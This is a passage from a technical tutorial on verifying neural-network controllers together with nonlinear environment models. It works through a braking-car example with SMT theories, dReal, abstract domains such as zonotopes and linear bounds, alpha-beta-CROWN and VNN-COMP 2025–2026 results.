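(assert (= u (ite (> (* 3.0 v) d) (- (* 3.0 v) d) 0.0)))
(assert (> (- v (* 0.5 u) (* 0.05 v v)) 3.0))
(check-sat)
```

QF_NRA stands for quantifier-free nonlinear real arithmetic, and "ite" means "if, then, else". The equation of motion appears without approximation. The Boolean search has two cases to try.

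Suppose first that the car does not brake, so 3v ≤ d and u = 0. The distance d is at most 10, so v ≤ 3.333. A violation requires v − 0.05v² > 3. At these speeds the left side increases with v and does not reach 3 until v = 3.675, so this case contains no violation.

Now suppose that the car brakes, so 3v > d and u = 3v − d. The next speed becomes

v′ = 0.5d − 0.5v − 0.05v²

and v′ > 3 rearranges to d > 6 + v + 0.1v². The distance must also be less than 3v and at most 10. A suitable distance can exist only if 6 + v + 0.1v² is less than both. Within the car's range of speeds, it is less than 3v only when v is above 3.675, and less than 10 only when v is below 3.062. No speed meets both conditions, so the query is unsatisfiable and v′ ≤ 3 holds for the whole rectangle.

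The same two formulas give the exact maximum behind the rounded figure of 2.78. For a fixed distance, v′ rises with v until the car starts to brake at v = d/3, and falls after that. The peak is higher for larger distances, so the maximum is at d = 10 and v = 10/3, where

v′ = 10/3 − 0.05 × 100/9 = 25/9

or about 2.778. An SMT solver answers only yes or no, but a user can close in on this number by changing the limit in the last assertion. With v′ > 2.77 the query is satisfiable, and with v′ > 2.78 it is not.

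### Why polynomials are decidable but costly

The argument for the car used the fact that every polynomial in one variable changes sign only finitely often. For example, v² − 20v + 60 is zero at about 3.675 and 16.325. These two points divide the number line into three intervals, and the sign is constant within each. To find where the polynomial is negative, a solver only has to test one value from each interval and the two points themselves. It can store the first point exactly, as "the smaller root of v² − 20v + 60", instead of rounding it to 3.675.

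With more variables, a solver can eliminate them one at a time, as the argument above eliminated d. In 1948 Alfred Tarski published a proof that this elimination always succeeds, even for formulas with "for all" and "there exists", so the theory is decidable. In 1975 George Collins published cylindrical algebraic decomposition, the first method that was practical for small problems. It divides the space of the variables into cells in which no polynomial in the formula changes sign. Z3 and cvc5 use versions of it.

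In the worst case, the number of cells grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables, so adding one variable squares the number of cells. John Canny showed in 1988 that quantifier-free formulas can be decided using only a polynomial amount of memory, but solvers do not use his method because it is slow on formulas of practical size.

Time steps add more computation than neurons do. Once the Boolean search has fixed every ReLU as active or inactive, each neuron's value is a linear formula in the state, so the solver can substitute that formula for the neuron's variable, leaving only d and v. The highest power of v in the formula for speed doubles with each time step, from 2 after one step to 1,024 after ten. A user can keep the powers low by giving each intermediate speed its own variable, but the decomposition must then handle ten more variables.

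### Sine and the integers hidden in it

Angles bring in sines and cosines, whether they belong to a car's heading, a robot's joint or a pendulum. Over an unlimited range, sine makes the theory undecidable. The reason is that sine is zero at every whole multiple of π and nowhere else. A formula can pin down π as the number p between 3 and 4 with sin(p) = 0. The equation

sin(p × x) = 0

then holds exactly when x is a whole number. Any polynomial equation over the integers therefore becomes a query about real numbers with sine, and an algorithm for all such queries would contradict Matiyasevich's theorem.

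This proof needs sine over an unlimited range. If a car's heading stays between −180 and 180 degrees, sine has only three zeros, and the formula can no longer define the integers. The proof then fails, but that does not give us an algorithm. According to *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026), a physics paper, polynomial arithmetic is the only o-minimal structure known to have a decidable theory. In an o-minimal structure, every set of real numbers that a formula can describe consists of finitely many points and intervals.

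### The exponential, and networks with sigmoids

The exponential function describes how a drug leaves the blood or how a room cools. It is also part of two common activation functions, tanh and the sigmoid σ(x) = exp(x)/(exp(x) + 1). Unlike sine, it does not oscillate, so there is no obvious way to define the integers with it. In the 1950s Tarski asked whether real arithmetic remains decidable with the exponential added, a question now known as Tarski's exponential function problem.

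Isac and colleagues prove that the question is equivalent to one about neural networks. An algorithm that could decide every formula with exponentials could verify sigmoid networks, because the equations e = exp(x) and y × (e + 1) = e express a sigmoid with input x and output y using only the exponential and polynomials.

The other direction is more surprising, because a network only adds its values, multiplies them by constants and applies activation functions. It has no multiplication of two variables. But one of the functions the theorem covers is NLReLU, defined as τ(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1), where ln is the natural logarithm. For numbers a, b and c that are at least 1, the condition

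τ(a − 1) + τ(b − 1) = τ(c − 1)

amounts to ln a + ln b = ln c, or a × b = c. Every real number is the difference of two numbers of at least 1, so this extends to all products. Read backwards, τ also gives the exponential. An algorithm that verified every network with these functions would therefore settle Tarski's problem.

The theorem is about networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, so it does not rule out an easier method for networks with only sigmoids. Tools can also still settle particular queries, and many do so for sigmoid networks by using bounds. In 2023 Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm guaranteed to finish with the correct answer on every query about a network with smooth activation functions.

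The problem was still open in September 2026, when *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* described decidability as Tarski's conjecture. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that the theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. An algorithm has to recognise when two expressions with exponentials are exactly equal, not just equal in their first thousand digits, and Schanuel's conjecture rules out equalities that have no algebraic explanation.

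### dReal and answers within an error δ

A solver doesn't need to recognise exact equality if the user accepts a small error. Isac and colleagues cite one such result, that bounding the output of a sigmoid or ReLU network up to an error ε is NP-complete. The SMT solver dReal applies the idea to general formulas, using a theory that Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke published in 2012. The user gives every variable a bounded range and chooses a positive number δ, such as 0.001. The formula may contain polynomials, sines, exponentials and other functions that a computer can evaluate to any accuracy.

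dReal has two possible answers. "Unsatisfiable" means that the original formula has no solution. "δ-satisfiable" means that a weakened formula has one, in which every constraint may fail by up to δ. For example, f(x) > 0 becomes f(x) > −δ, and f(x) = 0 becomes "f(x) is between −δ and δ". The two answers overlap. If the original formula has no solution but the weakened one does, dReal may correctly return either.

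When a user searches for a violation, "unsatisfiable" therefore proves that the model meets the requirement. "δ-satisfiable" means only that the system violates the requirement or comes within a small error of doing so. With this second answer, dReal also returns a small box of values, and running the model from a point in the box may reveal a real violation. If it does not, the user can try again with a smaller δ.

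The car's requirement leaves a margin of 3 − 25/9, or about 0.22. With δ = 0.001, the weakened query still has no solution, so dReal must return "unsatisfiable". If the requirement were v′ ≤ 2.7778, it would hold by only about 0.00002, and with the same δ the solver may return "δ-satisfiable". If the limit were exactly 25/9, the requirement would still be true, but the weakened query would have a solution for every positive δ. dReal would then not be guaranteed to prove the requirement for any δ, although polynomial arithmetic decides it exactly.

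To reach its answers, dReal calculates bounds over a box of values, discards boxes that cannot contain a solution, and splits the rest. Consider speeds from 2 to 3 and all distances from 8 to 10. The next speed is at most 3, minus a drag of at least 0.05 × 2² = 0.2, so it is at most 2.8 and the box contains no violation. Splitting the remaining speeds at 3.4 and 3.6 is enough to finish the proof:

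| Speeds | Least braking u | Least drag loss | Upper bound on v′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 to 3.4 | 0 | 0.45 | 2.95 |
| 3.4 to 3.6 | 0.2 | 0.578 | 2.922 |
| 3.6 to 4 | 0.8 | 0.648 | 2.952 |

These bounds are looser than the true maximum of 2.778, but they are all below 3. The splitting always ends because dReal can stop once a box is so small that its values differ by less than the permitted error. But with several state variables, the number of boxes can become very large.

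### Bits, for quantised networks and digital hardware

Theories of real numbers cannot describe what happens when a number falls outside the range the hardware can store. Suppose a cheap controller stores values as signed 8-bit integers in steps of 0.1, so it can represent −12.8 to 12.7. When a car is half a metre from the obstacle and moving at 4.5 metres per second, the braking value 3v − d should be 13.0. In the controller, this wraps around to −12.6, the ReLU turns it into zero, and the car does not brake.

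The theory of bit-vectors models this behaviour exactly. Its values are fixed-length strings of bits, and its operations are those of a processor, including wrap-around. It suits quantised networks, which use small integers to save memory and power, and digital environments, such as a communication protocol or a memory controller. The theory is decidable because it has finitely many values. Solvers usually translate the formula into a circuit of true-or-false values and pass it to a Boolean solver. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete for words of a fixed length.

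Multiplication takes the most computation, because multiplying two 32-bit numbers involves 1,024 products of single bits and the additions that combine them. SMT-LIB also has a theory of floating-point numbers, in which every operation rounds its result as a processor does. Floating-point circuits are even larger, so a solver can take too long to answer a bit-exact query about even a modest network. Z3 and cvc5 support both theories, and Bitwuzla specialises in them.

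Marabou has no bit-vectors, but researchers have used its rounding and clipping constraints to encode the quantisation when verifying quantised networks. This encoding describes hardware that stops at its largest value, but not hardware that wraps around, like the faulty brake.

Bit-vectors represent physical quantities poorly, because a quantity such as a car's speed varies continuously rather than in steps of, say, 0.1. A query can use real arithmetic for the physics and bit-vectors only for the controller, but it then has to convert between the two, and solvers are often slow on queries that mix them.

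### Tables and unknown components

The solver assumes only that an uninterpreted function gives equal outputs for equal inputs. Such a function can stand for an unmodelled part of the environment. Suppose the slope of the road adds an unknown amount w(d), between −0.1 and 0.1, to the car's next speed. The car still meets its requirement, as it did with an unknown gust of wind of the same size.

An ordinary variable would work as well as w(d) for a single car and a single step, but not when the formula uses the slope twice. For example, the solver might check whether two identical cars that start at the same distance and speed have the same speed half a second later. If each car's slope were a separate variable, the solver could set one to +0.1 and the other to −0.1 and report a false counterexample. Using w(d) prevents this because the solver must then give both cars the same slope.

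The user can state the limits on w only at particular distances, since stating them for every distance would need a "for all". Stating them for each distance at which the formula uses w is enough, because no other value of w can affect the answer.

The theory of arrays describes tables that can change. Its read operation returns the last value written to an entry, and its write operation changes only the entry it writes to. The theory suits an environment with a memory, such as a warehouse whose shelves fill and empty. If a table is small and never changes, a list of cases in linear arithmetic is simpler.

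Tables and unknown functions are of little use without arithmetic, so solvers have to combine theories. Isac and colleagues recall the standard way to do this, the Nelson–Oppen method. Each theory's solver works on its own part of the formula, and the solvers exchange equalities between shared variables. If the arithmetic solver derives d₁ ≤ d₂ and d₂ ≤ d₁, it passes on d₁ = d₂, and the function solver derives w(d₁) = w(d₂). The method decides quantifier-free formulas if both theories are decidable, they have no symbols in common, and every satisfiable formula in either theory is also satisfiable over an infinite set of values. Bit-vectors fail the last condition because an 8-bit string has only 256 possible values, so solvers need a modified method for them.

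### Comparing the theories

The entries below are for quantifier-free formulas.

| Theory | What it adds to an environment model | Decidable? | Cost in the worst case | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear real arithmetic, piecewise-linear functions | Weighted sums, limits, switches | Yes | NP-complete | Z3, cvc5, Marabou |
| Linear arithmetic with integers | Gears, counters, digital readings | Yes | NP-complete | Z3, cvc5; Gurobi for bounded problems |
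| Polynomial real arithmetic | Drag, products, quotients, roots | Yes | NP-hard; the usual method is doubly exponential | Z3, cvc5; dReal within δ |
| Polynomials and the exponential | Decay, cooling, sigmoids | Open | Unknown | dReal within δ; cvc5, incomplete |
| Polynomials and unrestricted sine | Headings, joints, pendulums | No | No general algorithm exists | dReal within δ on bounded ranges; cvc5, incomplete |
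| Bit-vectors and floating point | Quantised networks, digital hardware | Yes | NP-complete for fixed word lengths | Z3, cvc5, Bitwuzla |
| Arrays and uninterpreted functions | Tables, memory, unknown parts | Yes | NP-complete | Z3, cvc5 |

Polynomial arithmetic is the natural choice for the braking car because it needs no approximation and the model has only two state variables. A user with a larger network might prefer to replace v² with linear constraints and use the theory in the first row, which specialised tools such as Marabou support.

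An SMT solver may take too long to answer even when the theory is decidable. Li and colleagues, whose tutorial presents the rival tool alpha-beta-CROWN, write that methods based on solvers such as Z3 and dReal typically scale poorly on closed loops, partly because they make little use of GPU parallelism. SMT solvers are still useful for checking smaller formulas produced by other methods. For example, *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes training a certificate function on samples of a system's behaviour and then using SMT queries to check it against the full model.

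## Choose an abstract domain

Abstract interpretation can use an environment model if every operation in the model has a sound abstract transformer, a rule that takes a shape containing every possible input of the operation and returns a shape containing every possible output. This is the only condition, so it does not require an algorithm that decides formulas containing the operation. For example, adding an unrestricted sine to real arithmetic makes it undecidable, but sine has a simple transformer that returns the interval from −1 to 1 for any angle.

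If each operation has a sound transformer, any finite sequence of operations has one too, because the shape each step produces contains every input the next step can receive. For the car, the sequence is the weighted sum 3v − d, the ReLU, the square v², and the weighted sum v − 0.5u − 0.05v². A final shape with no speed above 3 proves the requirement.

A transformer can be sound but too imprecise to be useful, like the one above for a car whose heading stays within a tenth of a radian. Its precision depends largely on the abstract domain, the family of shapes it uses. The car's highest next speed is exactly 25/9, or about 2.778, so a domain can overestimate it by about 0.22 and still prove v′ ≤ 3.

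### Boxes

A box stores a lower and an upper limit for each variable and nothing else. For a weighted sum, the verifier takes whichever limit of each term makes the sum largest, and then whichever makes it smallest. It applies a ReLU to both limits. For a product, it multiplies the limits in all four combinations and keeps the extremes. For the car, the ranges from the first section still hold: 3v − d lies between −4 and 4, and u between 0 and 4. Since v² lies between 4 and 16, v′ is at most

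4 − 0.5 × 0 − 0.05 × 4 = 3.8

The proof fails because the figure of 3.8 comes from values that cannot occur together. It assumes a car that travels at 4 metres per second, does not brake, and has the drag of a car travelling at 2. A box does not represent the fact that u and v² both depend on v, and for the same reason it bounds v − v between −2 and 2 instead of giving 0.

Boxes take little memory and computation because they need only two numbers per variable, and they become precise when the ranges are narrow. They work best with splitting, which the branch-and-bound part of this section describes.

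### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes each variable as a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1. The car starts with

v = 3 + e₁ and d = 9 + e₂

Weighted sums are exact, because the verifier can add the multiples of each symbol. Here 3v − d = 3e₁ − e₂, and v − v is 0. This exactness is useful for controllers whose inputs are differences. In the cruise-control benchmark that Akinwande and colleagues describe, a fixed first layer uses the positions and speeds of both cars to compute the network's inputs, which are the gap to the car in front and the difference in speed.

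A ReLU is also exact if its input never changes sign. Otherwise the zonotope cannot follow the kink, so it encloses the ReLU's graph in a strip between two parallel lines. For an input z between −4 and 4, the lines are 0.5z and 0.5z + 2. A new symbol e₃ records the position within the strip:

u = 0.5z + 1 + e₃ = 1 + 1.5e₁ − 0.5e₂ + e₃

For a product, the verifier multiplies out the brackets, keeps the constant and the multiples of single symbols, and encloses the rest. The square of the speed is 9 + 6e₁ + e₁². The last term lies between 0 and 1, so another symbol can replace it:

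v² = 9.5 + 6e₁ + 0.5e₄

Putting these together gives

v′ = 2.025 − 0.05e₁ + 0.25e₂ − 0.5e₃ − 0.025e₄

The largest possible value is 2.025 + 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.025 = 2.85, which proves the requirement. The coefficient of e₁ shows why the zonotope succeeds where the box failed. A higher starting speed adds 1 to the next speed directly but subtracts 0.75 through braking and 0.3 through drag. The zonotope lets these three effects nearly cancel, which the box cannot do.

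The bound depends on how the user writes the square. If a tool treats v × v as a product of two arbitrary numbers, it can only place the leftover term between −1 and 1, and its bound rises to 2.9.

The zonotope still contains combinations of values that no real car can have. Its bound of 2.85 comes from a car travelling at 2 metres per second with u = −2, which means that braking pushes the car forward. The zonotope includes this case because the lower line of the strip drops below zero. Each kink and product also adds a symbol, and in a long calculation tools have to merge symbols, which discards some of the dependence between variables.

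### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation keeps a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound for each value, and the two need not be parallel. Huan Zhang and colleagues published a version for neural networks, CROWN, in 2018, and Gagandeep Singh and colleagues followed with the closely related DeepPoly domain in 2019. Weighted sums are again exact. For a ReLU whose input z can change sign, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph, which for the car gives 0.5z + 2. The lower line is αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

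The method works backwards from the quantity of interest. Since v′ falls as u and v² rise, an upper bound on v′ needs lower bounds on both. The bound v² ≥ 6v − 9 holds because (v − 3)² is never negative, and its line touches the curve at v = 3. Substituting it and u ≥ α(3v − d) into the equation of motion gives

v′ ≤ v − 0.5α(3v − d) − 0.05(6v − 9)

v′ ≤ (0.7 − 1.5α)v + 0.5αd + 0.45

Only d and v remain, so the verifier can read off the maximum by setting each to one of its limits. The result depends heavily on α:

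- With α = 0, the bound is 0.7v + 0.45, which reaches 3.25 at v = 4.
- With α = 1, it is −0.8v + 0.5d + 0.45, which reaches 3.85 at v = 2 and d = 10.
- With α = 7/15, v cancels out and leaves 7d/30 + 0.45, which reaches 2.783 at d = 10.

DeepPoly and the original CROWN set α to 0 or 1, depending on whether more of the input range is negative or positive. In this example the negative and positive parts are equal, and both choices fail. With α = 1 the bound is worse than the box's. A later version, α-CROWN, optimizes the slopes by gradient ascent, which would bring α close to 7/15.

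With α = 1/2 the formula gives 2.85, the same as the zonotope, because the sides of the zonotope's strip are parallel. The lower line must therefore have the same slope as the upper one. The remaining error of 0.006 at α = 7/15 comes from the square. If the line touches the curve at v = 10/3 instead of 3, and α is 4/9, the bound is exactly 25/9.

The verifier needs the range of a ReLU's input before it can draw the lines for that ReLU. Li and colleagues note that the simplest and tightest way to find this range is to run the same backward procedure on the part of the calculation that leads up to the ReLU. One backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, which is why these bounds suit GPUs.

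### Polyhedra and star sets

A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities, so it can record any linear relation between any variables. It represents weighted sums exactly. The tightest convex shape around one ReLU is a triangle, which for the car has the sides u ≥ 0, u ≥ z and u ≤ 0.5z + 2. Unlike the other domains so far, a polyhedron can keep both lower sides instead of choosing one line. It approximates products with several linear inequalities, and v² with as many tangent lines as the user wants.

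With the single tangent v² ≥ 6v − 9, the inequalities give

v′ ≤ 0.7v + 0.45 − 0.5 × max(0, 3v − d)

For d = 10, the right side rises with v until the car begins to brake at v = 10/3, and then falls. Its maximum is 2.783, the same as the best linear bound. The two agree because adding 8/15 of u ≥ 0 to 7/15 of u ≥ 3v − d gives u ≥ (7/15)(3v − d). Searching for the best α is therefore equivalent to searching for the best combination of the polyhedron's inequalities.

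General polyhedra require too much computation for most networks. Classic polyhedron algorithms convert between describing a polyhedron by its inequalities and by its corners, and a box in 20 dimensions needs only 40 inequalities but has more than a million corners.

Star sets avoid this conversion. Like a zonotope, a star set has a centre and directions, but it can restrict its symbols with any linear constraints, not just to the range from −1 to 1. A linear map changes only the centre and the directions. For a ReLU whose input range contains the kink, the verifier can add the three sides of the triangle as constraints, or split the star into one part with z ≤ 0 and another with z ≥ 0. Splitting is exact, but each neuron can double the number of stars. With either method, the verifier finds the range of a variable by solving linear programs, which optimize a linear function under linear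 constraints.

NNV and nnenum both use star sets. According to the description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, NNV first samples the network for violations, then tries looser approximations, and finally uses exact cutting where it can. After an exact analysis, NNV can return the complete set of inputs that violate a property, so abstract interpretation can sometimes produce counterexamples.

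Cutting does not improve the car's bound of 2.783, because the triangle did not cause the remaining error. Only a better approximation of v² can reduce that error.

### Polynomial zonotopes

A polynomial zonotope also keeps products and powers of its symbols. The square of the speed stays exactly 9 + 6e₁ + e₁², and multiplying two quantities no longer has to lose anything. With the zonotope's strip for the ReLU, the next speed becomes

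v′ = 2.05 − 0.05e₁ + 0.25e₂ − 0.5e₃ − 0.05e₁²

This is largest at e₁ = −0.5, e₂ = 1 and e₃ = −1, where it equals 2.8125. Most of the remaining error comes from the strip. A parabola fits the kink better. For z between −4 and 4, z/2 + z²/8 + 1/4 is within 1/4 of the ReLU, whereas the middle of the strip can be off by 1. With the parabola, the highest value of v′ is about 2.781.

Each multiplication can raise the degree and the number of terms, so tools must eventually simplify the polynomials. Finding the maximum of a polynomial over a box is also hard in general, so tools usually compute an upper bound instead. Polynomial zonotopes are most useful when the environment multiplies state variables over many steps. Taylor models, which pair a polynomial with an error interval, serve a similar purpose in continuous time.

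The figures in this table are for the whole starting rectangle, without splitting:

| Domain | What it remembers | Upper bound on v′ | Proves v′ ≤ 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Each variable's limits | 3.8 | No |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | Two linear functions of the inputs | 3.85 | No |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | The same | 3.25 | No |
| Zonotope | Linear dependence on shared symbols | 2.85 | Yes |
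| Polynomial zonotope, strip for ReLU | Also products and powers of symbols | 2.813 | Yes |
| Linear bounds, α = 7/15 | Two linear functions of the inputs | 2.783 | Yes |
| Polyhedron or star set | Any linear relation | 2.783 | Yes |
| Polynomial zonotope, parabola for ReLU | Products and powers of symbols | 2.781 | Yes |
| Exact answer | | 2.778 | Yes |

### What alpha-beta-CROWN accepts

The tool alpha-beta-CROWN is built on linear bounds. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, it accepts any function that a user can write as a computation graph. This is a finite network of nodes without cycles, in which each node holds an input, a constant or an elementary operation on earlier nodes. The inputs must range over a box. The braking car is a short PyTorch module:

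```
class BrakingCar(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        d, v = x[:, 0:1], x[:, 1:2]
        u = torch.relu(3 * v - d)
        return v - 0.5 * u - 0.05 * v**2
```

The user then states that x lies between [8, 2] and [10, 4] and asks the tool to verify that the output is below 3. The interface takes only strict inequalities on outputs. The user can also request bounds on the output, or the linear functions used to compute them, instead of a verdict.

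The tutorial lists some of the operators the tool supports. These are the ones most likely to appear in an environment model, with typical uses:

| Operators | Typical use |
|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, matrix multiplication | Time steps, linear dynamics |
| Multiplication, powers, squares | Drag, kinetic energy, force times grip |
| Division, reciprocal, square root | Time to collision, distance between two points |
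| Sine, cosine, tangent, arctangent | Headings, joints, steering |
| Exponential, logarithm | Drug clearance, cooling |
| Maximum, minimum, absolute value, clipping | Limits on actuators, worst of several quantities |

Networks in the same graph can use ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, GELU, softmax and convolution. Adding an operator to the tool only requires a method for computing linear lower and upper bounds on it over any given input range.

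For sine, the lines depend on how the curve bends. Between 0 and π it bends downwards, so the line through its two end points lies below it and a tangent lies above it. Between −π and 0 these roles are reversed. If the range includes both kinds of bend, the tool uses tangents on both sides. For a heading θ between 0 and 0.5 radians, suitable lines are

0.958θ ≤ sin θ ≤ 0.969θ + 0.0052

which are never more than about 0.011 apart.

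For a product xy, the tool uses the McCormick inequalities, which are the tightest linear bounds available when x and y can each take any value in a range. Suppose a driver's pedal p lies between 0 and 4 and the grip g of the road between 0.5 and 1. The force pg then satisfies

pg ≥ 0.5p and pg ≥ p + 4g − 4

pg ≤ p and pg ≤ 0.5p + 4g − 2

The first inequality on each line is intuitive, because the force is at least half the pedal value and at most all of it. The tool uses either one lower and one upper bound or a weighted average of each pair. In the middle of the ranges, at p = 2 and g = 0.75, the true force is 1.5, but the inequalities allow anything from 1 to 2.

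### Logical conditions and derivatives

The verifier can also handle requirements that combine several inequalities. If they are joined by "and", it proves each one separately. If they are joined by "or", it computes bounds for all of them together and accepts a region as soon as one inequality holds throughout it. That inequality can differ from region to region. It rewrites more complicated combinations as an "and" of "or" conditions.

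An implication can be rewritten as an "or". The property from the section on queries, that the car brakes with at least 0.4 whenever its speed is at least 3.6, becomes "v < 3.6 or u ≥ 0.4". Neither alternative holds over the whole rectangle. But if the verifier splits the rectangle at v = 3.5, every car in the slower part satisfies v < 3.6, and every car in the faster part brakes with at least 3 × 3.5 − 10 = 0.5.

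Implications also help with starting regions that are not boxes. If only cars with d + v ≤ 13 matter, the user can keep the rectangle and verify "d + v > 13 or v′ < 3". Li and colleagues use this method for Lyapunov conditions, which usually hold only inside a curved region. Checking such a condition over the entire surrounding box would probably fail even if it holds inside the region.

Some requirements concern rates of change, so the verifier must bound a derivative. The tool adds nodes to the graph that calculate the derivative by the chain rule, then bounds them like any others. For the car, the derivative of v′ with respect to v is 1 − 0.1v when the brake is off and −0.5 − 0.1v when it is on, so it lies between −0.9 and 0.8 over the whole rectangle. Li and colleagues use this feature for systems in continuous time, where a proof may need the gradient of a Lyapunov function.

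### What does not fit

A computation graph has no cycles, so it cannot express some common parts of simulators, such as a loop that repeats until the car stops. The user has to fix the number of time steps and copy the model once for each. If a simulator finds a force by iterating until an equation balances, the user has to replace the iteration with a formula or a fixed number of rounds.

Inputs must also be bounded, since a box has finite ends. This is seldom a problem for speeds and distances, but a normally distributed gust of wind has no largest value, so the user must cut off the distribution and account for the values beyond the cutoff. Bounded inputs can still produce an unbounded result. If a model divides by the difference in speed between two cars and that difference can be zero, the quotient has no finite bounds. Splitting the range doesn't fix this, because one piece will always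 contain zero.

Sudden jumps, such as a gear change or a collision, are harder to match to a domain. The tutorial's list contains no rounding or if-then-else operator, though it is not presented as complete. PyRAT, a verifier based on zonotopes, supports rounding down. Any jump has a sound transformer, because a box or strip can cover both sides, but the bounds stay loose until the verifier splits the range at the jump.

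### Branch and bound

The simplest version of branch and bound splits the input box. Suppose the verifier uses linear bounds with α = 0 on the car and places the tangent to v² in the middle of each range of speeds:

| Speeds | Brake | Upper bound on v′ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | On or off | 3.25 | Split at 3 |
| 2 to 3 | On or off | 2.563 | Proved |
| 3 to 4 | On or off | 3.213 | Split at 3.5 |
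| 3 to 3.5 | On or off | 2.891 | Proved |
| 3.5 to 4 | Always on | 2.641 | Proved |

As the pieces shrink, the tangent follows the curve more closely. Its greatest error on a range of width w is (w/2)², so halving the width reduces the error to a quarter. The kink also disappears from some pieces, such as the last one, where the braking is exactly 3v − d.

Li and colleagues describe two rules for choosing which variable to split. The first cuts the longest side of the box. The second multiplies each side's length by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and cuts the side with the largest product. On the car both sides have length 2, so the first rule gives a tie. The bound 0.7v + 0.45 does not contain d, so the second rule splits the speed. The choice becomes important with many state variables, since halving every side of a six-dimensional box produces 64 pieces. A GPU can process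 tens of thousands of pieces at once.

The verifier can instead split on a neuron, assuming z ≤ 0 in one case and z ≥ 0 in the other. This makes the ReLU exact, but the assumption has to enter the bound somehow. In the case without braking, the tangent gives v′ ≤ 0.7v + 0.45, and over the whole rectangle this is still 3.25. The verifier must use the fact that d − 3v is at least zero in this case. It can add any positive multiple β of that quantity to the upper bound:

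v′ ≤ 0.7v + 0.45 + β(d − 3v)

With β = 7/30, the speed cancels out and the bound is 2.783. In the case with braking, β = 4/15 gives the same bound. These multipliers are the "beta" in alpha-beta-CROWN, and the adjustable slopes are the "alpha".

Splitting on neurons restores completeness when the whole problem consists only of ReLUs and linear conditions, because the verifier then does the same case analysis as an SMT solver. PyRAT's developers describe their tool as complete for ReLU networks under these conditions in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

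For a model with drag or a sine, the verifier must split the ranges of the curved operations as well as fix the neurons. If the bounds tighten as the pieces shrink and the tool tests a point in each piece, it eventually finds any violation of v′ ≤ 3, because speeds close to a violating one also break the limit. It also eventually proves any requirement that holds with some margin. If the limit were exactly 25/9, however, the piece containing the fastest case could stay undecided forever. dReal leaves the same gap when a requirement holds with no margin. In practice, a time limit usually stops the search long before such a case matters.

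### Competition results

The annual network competition compares tools from several of these domains on machines of equal cost. The machines are not identical, since each team chooses from a short list: in 2026 nnenum ran without a GPU, while most other tools used one. Eight teams submitted tools in 2025, of which one withdrew, and there were 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues placed alpha-beta-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. In 2026 there were 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. Each benchmark was worth up to 100 points, so a perfect score in the regular track was 2,400. These are the leading tools and nnenum, with the 2026 scores that Ladner and colleagues report:

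| Tool | Main shapes | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | Linear bounds | 1 | 1 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | Linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets | – | 2 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes | 3 | 3 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | Abstraction within an SMT-style search | 2 | 4 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | Star sets | 5 | 5 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 4 | 6 | 1,055.5 |
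| Bright | Linear bounds | – | 7 | 1,000.5 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 6 | 11 | 489.3 |

Ladner and colleagues conclude that, as in 2025, the best tools propagate linear bounds on a GPU within a branch-and-bound search. The ranking is only a rough guide to the domains, because teams also differ in engineering effort and in how many benchmarks they enter. For instance, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak developed Vibecheck, a newcomer that combines most of the shapes in this section, in about two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

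Two of the weaker entrants help show what splitting contributes. SuperSimple uses the same bound-propagation library as alpha-beta-CROWN but never splits. Agate uses boxes, the least precise domain, and splits the inputs. A late bug spoiled Agate's counterexamples and left it with a score of zero, but its count of proofs is still informative. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, Agate proved 85 of the 139 true properties and SuperSimple proved 54. On a malware classifier with about 4,000 inputs, SuperSimple proved 120 of 121 and Agate proved none. Many environment models, like the ACAS Xu networks, have only a handful of inputs, in their case state variables, so a verifier that splits the inputs can prove many properties even with simple shapes.

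Most of the benchmarks concern networks alone, but four of them include part of an environment or a physical calculation:

- Cersyve contains control tasks with two to six state variables. Each file already combines a safety certificate with the controller and the system's dynamics.
- LSNC-ReLU asks whether a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable, using a Lyapunov function.
- ML4ACOPF checks a network that predicts settings for a power grid. Its file includes the grid's equations, with squares, sines and cosines, because VNN-LIB could not express them.
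- The nonlinear cruise-control benchmark was new in 2026 and exists only in VNN-LIB 2.0. The organisers had not yet received a description of it when they published their report.

The table gives the number of instances each tool solved, by proof or counterexample. A dash means the report lists no result.

| Tool | Cersyve (12) | LSNC-ReLU (80) | ML4ACOPF (69) | Cruise control (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
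| alpha-beta-CROWN | 12 | 80 | 68 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 12 | 80 | 66 | 49 |
| PyRAT | 11 | 8 | 40 | 49 |
| NeuralSAT | 12 | – | 48 | – |
| CORA | 11 | – | – | – |
| n2v | 6 | – | 16 | 39 |
| NNV | 5 | 9 | 19 | 19 |

Support for nonlinear environments is therefore concentrated in a few tools. On ML4ACOPF, alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck solved almost every instance, including models with several hundred inputs. On LSNC-ReLU, they were the only tools to prove that a property held, since PyRAT and NNV only found violations. The alpha-beta-CROWN team had an advantage on LSNC-ReLU because it proposed the benchmark and, in 2025, reported that a new technique for discarding parts of the search had more than halved the running time on neural Lyapunov functions. Vibecheck matched alpha-beta-CROWN on this benchmark without that earlier work.

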